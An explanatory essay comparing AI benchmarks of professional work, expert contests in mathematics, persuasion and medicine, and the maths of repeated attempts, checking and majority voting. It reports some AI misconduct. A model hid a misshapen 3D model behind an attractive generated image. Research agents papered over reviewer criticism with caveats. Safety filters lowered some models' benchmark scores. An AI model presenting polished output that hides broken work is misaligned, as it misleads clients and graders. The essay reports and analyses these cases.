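The judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overstated their success. One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the overstatement. The client had asked for a bathroom redesign with a floor plan and realistic images. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which is difficult for current agents.

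The same weakness probably limits the critic that helps agents revise their work. It is also a reason to be cautious about tests graded by a model, particularly when a new system suddenly scores much higher.

### Tests that score the work differently

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI, released *GDPx* on 2 November 2026. It contains 206 tasks from 14 specialised data companies, covering 11 domains that include law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose domains where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They argue that choosing domains by their share of GDP would be a mistake, because AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from a few sectors that gain a lot from such models.

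Agents work in simulated workplaces and have eight hours by default. Under30CEO, a business site, describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

The best score at launch was 12%, for Claude Opus 5.5, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026)). All domains have equal weight, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 15% in the other nine, which means the zeros account for only a small part of its low total.

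Tamindir also reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. These filters block dangerous requests, for example about hacking or biological weapons. Without the cybersecurity, biology and alignment domains, Astra would have come first. GDPx therefore partly measures which work a company lets its model do. The ranking has changed since the launch. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in first place on 26 November, although they found it weak at software engineering.

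Agents' Last Exam has AI agents use tools to carry out long professional tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it with an advisory committee of more than 300 experts. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that GPT-5.5 led in June 2026 with 24.0% and Fable 5 came third with 22.0%. Fable 5 completed no tasks in the hardest tier, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*.

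Three months later, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 59.3%. That is a large improvement, but the overall score doesn't show whether Astra made progress on the hardest tier or mostly completed more of the easier tasks. The score may already be out of date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI included the exam in its launch charts for GPT-6.2.

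The best score on the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, from Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis, is 56.6%. This is a weighted share of the harder criteria that a system met, not the share of tasks it completed, so a system can reach 56.6% without producing any deliverable that a client would accept.

### How one model can score 10% and 59%

GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% on GDPx, 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, all within about two months. The table compares these tests with APEX-Agents, an earlier test of work in law, banking and consulting.

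| Test | Source of the tasks | Context and time | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | A brief and input files; up to 24 hours | Projects that most evaluators would accept | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | 14 specialised data companies | Simulated workplaces, some with thousands of files; eight hours by default | Pass or fail in some domains and partial credit in others, averaged over three attempts | 12% (at launch, November 2026) |
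| Agents' Last Exam | Berkeley researchers, advised by over 300 experts | Long tasks with tools | Tasks passed, across several tiers of difficulty | 59.3% (September 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professional work in three fields | Simulated workplaces with files and tools | At first, tasks passed in one attempt | 24.0% (January 2026) |

The rule for passing can greatly change a system's score. Suppose each task has four equally important criteria, and a system meets each of them 56.6% of the time. It will score 56.6% if it gets credit for each criterion it meets, but the same work will score about 10% (0.566⁴) if it has to meet all four and its failures are independent. In practice the gap would be smaller because failures tend to occur together. An agent that misunderstands the brief, for example, will miss several criteria at once.

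Artificial Analysis also runs GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, and scores it all-or-nothing. The best score is 33.4% (Artificial Analysis, *GDP.pdf Benchmark*). This score isn't directly comparable with the 56.6% on the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, because the tasks and scoring rules both differ.

Test-makers can also change how they score a test after publishing it. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported the share of its 480 tasks that agents passed in one attempt, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 24.0%. The main result in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* is now the average share of criteria passed, with a language model as the judge. Anyone who compared a new score with the old 24.0% would greatly overestimate the progress.

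GDPx's scoring rules vary by domain. Some news reports described Opus 5.5's 12% as the share of tasks it completed, but Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some domains give partial credit, so the share it fully completed could be lower.

The content of the work also affects the results. Mazeika and colleagues described GDPval as covering work that many professions share and models do well, such as writing and web search. Their own index includes far more video, 3D design and architecture. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the two tests' different results to the content and context of their tasks.

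### Are low scores just a result of choosing hard tasks?

A sceptic could object that anyone can build a test that AI fails. If designers look for tasks that models can barely do, a low score mostly reflects how well the designers searched, and we learn little about ordinary work.

Kan and colleagues call GDPx a "true frontier-level benchmark" and chose its domains accordingly. The companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, according to Tamindir, so they have a commercial reason to find work that models can't yet do. The launch results don't show that AI could do 12% of the work in these fields, let alone in the economy.

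The objection is weaker for the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues excluded whole categories that AI could already handle, but they did not remove individual projects because a model had solved them. To estimate how much excluding writing might matter, suppose it had made up a tenth of the index and AI could do nine in ten of those projects. The best score at launch would have more than quadrupled, from 2.5% to about 11%, but Fable 5.2's score would have risen only from 41.3% to about 46%.

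Defenders of hard tests reply that the difficulty is realistic, because few real jobs come with instructions as complete as GDPval's. Part of a lawyer's skill is knowing which of 2,000 documents to read. Ramez Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because those are easier to mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI doing much worse on real work than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

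I think the reply is right about real work but explains less of the low scores than its defenders suggest. The projects in the Remote Labor Index come with a complete brief and the necessary files, yet the first agents failed at least 97% of them, so messy context can't be the main reason. The failures fit better with the agents' poor visual skills and inability to check their work.

Messy context alone doesn't explain the zeros in GDPx's legal and financial tasks. APEX-Agents, which covers law and banking, also required agents to work with files and tools, and in January the best agent passed 24.0% of its tasks with a much older model. The GDPx tasks may be messier, but they may also be harder or have a stricter pass rule. To separate these explanations, researchers could give agents the same legal task twice, once with only the five relevant documents and once with those five hidden among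 2,000. GDPval included a similar experiment with shortened requests, but it tested only GPT-5.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do whole jobs. For example, an agent could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index without having to persuade a client that her idea won't work.

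In one respect, though, the index may be harder than freelance work. The launch instructions told agents not to ask questions, and they had one chance to submit. A freelancer who is unsure what the client wants can ask, and can usually make changes after the client has seen a draft. Some of the work evaluators rejected might have needed only one more round of comments.

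## AI against the best people in one field

The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index were experienced, but a client could hire them for about $22 an hour. Beating them is weak evidence that AI can beat the best people in a field. The best people are also much harder to test against, because there are so few of them. Many thousands of accountants have four years of experience, but only a few dozen people may be able to judge a new result in a narrow branch of algebraic geometry, and most of them have more important work to do than take a test. With so few participants, one person's bad day can change the outcome of the comparison.

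Top experts' best work also takes far longer than any test. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and an afternoon test would mostly have measured how quickly he could solve problems.

Grading may be the hardest part of testing AI against the best people in a field. An accountant can usually tell whether another accountant's spreadsheet is right, but a grader who could not have done the work herself may miss its mistakes or merits. Test-makers can avoid this by setting only problems whose answers they know. Because people have already solved these problems, a perfect score can show that AI has caught up with the experts on them, or is faster or more versatile, but not that it can do something no expert can.

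### What makes a contest fair

A fair contest should compare AI with people who are among the best at the task itself, not just eminent in their field. A famous surgeon, for example, is a poor baseline for a test of reading X-rays. The experts need their usual tools and enough time to do good work. They also need a stake in the result, because an expert on a flat fee has little reason to try hard. Researchers should report what resources the AI had, including how many attempts it made.

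Even a careful contest can leave the human score unclear. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT using 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote. About 40 people, ranging from undergraduates with strong competition records to people with PhDs, competed in eight teams. They had 4.5 hours and could search the internet but not use generative AI. The winning team got $1,000. The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, solved five problems, or 22%.

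Whether the model won depends on what counts as the human score. Counting every problem that at least one team solved gives a human score of 35%, well above the model's 22%, but it allows people eight attempts and the model one. The average team score of 19% is probably too low for a well-matched team, since no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI's best guess for the human score on the full benchmark was 30% to 50%, partly because the contest had a larger share of hard problems. But the same adjustment for difficulty implies that o4-mini should have scored about 37% on the full benchmark, and it scored 19%.

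### Mathematics

The MIT contest used no problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Scores on Tier 4 have risen very quickly. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese AI news site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original |
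| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The last score comes from a different version of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes explain very little of the rise, because even if all 19 problems had been impossible in their original form, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 8% of the other 31. Two of the remaining 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

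OpenAI's role in the benchmark is a more serious worry. The company funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, although the difference could be chance. Astra's score is even harder to explain by access, because Astra missed only one problem overall, and so at most one of those that Epoch AI still holds back.

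A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems cover so many branches of mathematics that probably no single person could solve all of Tier 4. On that basis, Astra has more range than any individual mathematician. It is less clear that Astra is better than specialists at problems in their own fields, because Epoch AI has no Tier 4 scores for specialists given enough time and incentive to do well.

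The format also leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Someone else chooses a question that has a definite answer, the model submits a short piece of code that returns an answer, and the grader checks that answer without asking for a proof. Results are much worse on problems without a known answer. Astra solved only 3% of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Nature reports a similar weakness in First Proof, a contest on research problems, where all four AI teams failed to solve the same three problems. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician on one of the teams, said the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea that the human solution had used to close the last gap.

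### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion, which has no answer key, by whether people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had online participants rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chat by text with a person or an AI, and then rate it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

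The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

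| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of research, some practice | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
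| AI | Six models | Instructions to rely on information | About 12.9 points |

This human baseline is far stronger than the one in mathematics. AI beat every group, and no individual did reliably better than the AI average. During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made about 54% more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved so little that it could have been chance.

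The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was therefore not more persuasive word for word, but it made more claims in the same time. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Speed is a real advantage for a campaign that sends text messages, but in a spoken debate nobody can take in 294 words at once.

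These may also have been the wrong experts to test. The canvassers did no better than the laypeople who had done well in the tournament, so skill at canvassing in person may not carry over to online chat. Debaters train to persuade judges by speaking. The rules also made the task harder, because persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

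The canvassers had a better chance to use their experience in a second contest, over donations to Save the Children, because their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is true of the increase but not of the total given. The ratio is also imprecise, since the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5p and 11.6p.

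After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

### Medicine

The claim that AI beats doctors usually concerns ordinary doctors. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two other co-authors published an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They reviewed articles published since January 2024 but ran no trial. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Licensed physicians are a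 professional baseline, so the claim doesn't cover the specialists whom other doctors call when they are stuck.

Their more controversial claim is that a doctor who supervises a better AI will make its decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor overrules it in ten. If the AI was wrong in six of those ten and the doctor corrects all six, the team gets 92 right. If the AI was wrong in only three and the doctor corrects those, the team gets 86 right, fewer than the AI alone. So for the claim to hold, the AI must be better than the doctor, and the doctor must be bad at spotting which of its answers are wrong. Emanuel thinks doctors are bad at this, and told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that they are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI.

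The trials give this only limited support. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) describes a trial in which doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. Doctors who consulted AI scored 82% if they saw its opinion after forming their own and 85% if they saw it before. AI alone scored 87%, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. *Study suggests physician’s medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025) reports that an earlier Stanford study also found that doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. Neither study clearly showed that doctors worsened or improved on the AI's performance.

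The American Medical Association disputed the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and said he didn't think so (Advisory Board (2026)). That doesn't refute Emanuel and colleagues, who limit their claim to cognitive tasks. Whyte's other objections are stronger. He complained that some of the studies were simulations and that others contradict the conclusion (Landymore (2026)). In one of the latter, most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot. A written case already contains the facts that a doctor would have to draw out of a frightened or forgetful patient, so an AI could do very well on written cases and still fail in a clinic.

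Some of the evidence comes from real patients. Medical Economics describes a trial of insulin dosing in which patients reached the right dose in 15 days with AI, compared with more than 56 days without it. That is a large benefit, but the trial compared AI with usual care, where a patient may wait weeks for an appointment, and such waits would slow even the best diabetes specialist.

Both sides have a financial interest. Fitt Insider points out that Vinod Khosla, who wrote the essay with Neal Khosla, invests in OpenAI, and that Neal runs a health company, Curai Health. The AMA's members could lose work to AI. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign real patients to AI, doctors using AI, or excellent specialists, and measure how the patients fared.

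### Open-ended research

In all three of these fields, the AI started with a clear assignment. Researchers also have to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such decisions with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it could not look up the findings, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers.

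The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail. Nine of them had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The human organisers fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

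The original authors gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model and, when those didn't work, concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

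Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. NeurIPS reviewers often disagree too, and when the conference had two committees review the same submissions, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. But scores of 1 and 2 are not borderline, and a second agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. The original authors had the advantage of spending months on their papers, but the agents left time and money unused, so a shortage of either probably didn't limit them.

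The agents fell short of a professional standard in research, but this was not a test against the very best researchers. Thousands of people a year, many of them students, publish at conferences like NeurIPS. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

### Jaggedness

GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed at that research project, scores 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI. This is an example of jaggedness, where a system is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that seem similar. Among people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this isn't true of AI.

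Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, suggested in April 2025 that the models of that time could count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He returned to the term in November 2026 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, after trying Claude Fable 5.2. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. He argues that Fable 5.2 meets the standard in many places but still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, so it is "almost" AGI.

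He gives varied examples of Fable 5.2's strengths. It turned a small USB keyboard into a games console on the first try, without public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When asked to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It also found a research question about company registration fees, gathered the data and wrote a paper, which estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1.

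The weaknesses are mostly in judgement. Mollick asked for an enjoyable website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them itself. The research paper grew to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same pattern in older models, which suggests it isn't limited to one system or user.

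Mollick's evidence supports "jagged" better than "AGI". His definition refers to human experts, but in his own field he compares the business plan with MBA students' work and the paper with second-year PhD students' work. He stopped the business before it had any customers, and says nobody has fully checked the paper's results. The label has also become less informative because he has applied it to models with very different abilities, released about a year and a half apart. A list of tasks on which a system beats or loses to named groups of people would be more useful.

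### From one field to many

If a person beat the best mathematicians, we would reasonably expect her to be good at physics too. Suppose two skills have a correlation of 0.6 among people. Someone three standard deviations above average at one, ahead of about 999 people in 1,000, will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above average at the other, around the 96th percentile. But this calculation works only for someone from the population in which we measured the correlation. AI systems learn differently from people, so we can't use human correlations to predict how good an AI that excels at mathematics will be at anything else.

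AlphaGo is the extreme case, since it beat the best Go players and could do nothing else. A general model that improves at mathematics usually improves elsewhere too, but by very different amounts. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scores almost 15 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4 but only 0.4 points higher on LifeSciBench, a biology test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering. The model that solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

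An AI system could also lose to the best people in every field and still have broad competence, which such contests don't measure. A family doctor can treat hundreds of conditions even if she knows less about hearts than a cardiologist, less about skin than a dermatologist, and less about every other specialty than the doctors who practice it.

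## Repeated attempts, voting and checking

Anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model on the same problem, which isn't possible with a human expert. In the simplest arrangement, each copy works on the whole problem alone, and then someone chooses one of the answers. If this were enough to make a professional-level system match the best experts, getting elite expertise would mostly be a matter of paying for more computing power. It is enough only if at least one copy produces an expert-level answer and someone can tell which one did.

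### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
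| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that fails 98 times in 100 can still be very useful to someone who can run it 100 times. But if a proof needs an idea that the model can't come up with, more attempts won't help.

The formula applies to a single problem, and it can mislead when *p* is an average over many. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt will solve about 87% of them in 100 attempts each. A model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others has the same average, but after 100 attempts it will still have solved only 2%.

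Real models fall between these extremes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early experiment, found that a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt each. With 250 attempts it solved 56%, which beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. But if every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. GPT-5 Pro showed the same pattern on much harder problems in late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems across both. With equal chances on every problem, we would expect about 11.

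### Picking out the right answer

A right answer among many attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 2% chance of being right, and produces 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. If a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones (49), only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, about 29%, are right.

More attempts don't improve this share, because 10,000 attempts would produce 200 right answers and 490 wrong ones that pass. With a better checker that accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 95% of the accepted answers would be right.

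The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index was worse than the checker in this example. It passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, so the evaluators had rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed.

For some of their work, mathematicians have a nearly perfect checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program that accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated theorem, uses only standard axioms and passes Lean's own checks from scratch. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Writing a proof in Lean can also take a huge amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known geometry question, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according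 to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the check.

Software tests are also easy to run, but a program can pass all of them and then fail on an input that nobody tested. Proofs in ordinary prose need people to check them, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), the research-problem contest, brought 30 experts together for two days to grade five AI systems on ten problems. It also began to penalise wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they were unsure.

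In that contest, a single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs Astra with far more computing, solved nine for $1,888. The first seven problems cost about $5 each, and the extra two cost about $926 each.

Strategy, law and taste have no comparable check. A lawyer who receives 100 draft contracts has to read them, and a bad clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. A company can follow only one of 100 proposed strategies, so it never finds out how the other 99 would have done.

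### Repeated attempts at open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still open. They are a good test of repeated attempts because nobody can look up the answers and Lean can check the proofs. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, chose 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Anyone who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

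Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the first run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
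|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. It solved two problems every time, three some of the time and the rest never. If it had had a 7% chance at every problem, it would probably have solved about 13 different problems, most of them only once. Trying again clearly helped on problems 548 and 571, but one attempt would have been enough for problems 74 and 126.

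Astra may still be able to solve the other problems, despite the 172 failures. If each attempt had had a 2% chance, 172 straight failures would happen about 3% of the time, so the average chance was probably lower than that. If it was 0.1% for every problem, 1,000 attempts at each would solve about 63% of them and, at $300 per attempt, cost about $17 million. If it was zero, the same spending would solve none. We can't tell from the experiment which is true.

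Some of Astra's successes also relied on the same argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged its two disproofs of problem 1 to be essentially the same and found only three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74.

Most earlier evidence on open problems is harder to interpret because people publish their successes but not their failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a new database of AI attempts at Erdős problems put the success rate at 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. If a thousand people each try a problem with a 1% chance of success, about ten will have a success to publish.

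Using a better model can achieve more than making more attempts. According to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, and many came from proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That figure covers only results, so it may leave out the computing used on failed attempts.

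The release also showed that AI results can be produced faster than they are checked. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 other papers, and a company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it includes only errors that OpenAI found within a day.

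### Majority voting

When there is no reliable checker, one option is to ask many copies of a model and take the most common answer. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability. If that probability is above 50%, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the chance approaches 100%. If it is below 50%, the chance approaches zero.

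With eleven voters, the majority is right when at least six are. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, which is the sum of the chances of getting six, seven and so on up to eleven right votes. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so the group does worse than any one member.

When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win the vote even if the model is right only 40% of the time, provided its wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives. But voting works only when answers can match, and eleven legal memos will rarely be the same.

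Voting is also a poor way to find rare insights. If two copies in 100 find the right proof and the other 98 agree on a plausible mistake, voting selects the mistake, whereas a good checker would have found the proof. *Large Language Monkeys* reported that, without automatic checks, the gains from majority voting and from using a separate model to score the answers both levelled off after several hundred samples.

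### When the copies make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, which is not true of language models. A standard correction from survey statistics uses *r*, the average correlation between two voters' errors. It is zero if their errors are unrelated and one if they always fail together. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance by *n*, but correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times larger. The group therefore carries about as much information as this number of independent voters:

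*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A thousand copies with a correlation (*r*) of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent voters. A million copies would also be equivalent to about 3.3, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*. If each copy is right 60% of the time, a majority of 1,000 independent voters would be right almost every time, but a majority of three would be right only about 65% of the time.

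Separate runs of one model on the same question are independent, since each run involves fresh random choices. Across a set of questions, however, the runs' results are correlated, because some questions are much harder for the model than others. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, that answer is practically certain to win a vote among a thousand runs.

Different models share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.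 Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. The models were fairly old and included GPT-4o. But newer models won't necessarily make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and found that more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random.

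That kind of agreement is a different measure from *r*, and it depends on the questions, because models that otherwise have little in common can pick the same tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the other models' answers to estimate how much agreement to expect from each pair. Earlier, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported that all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

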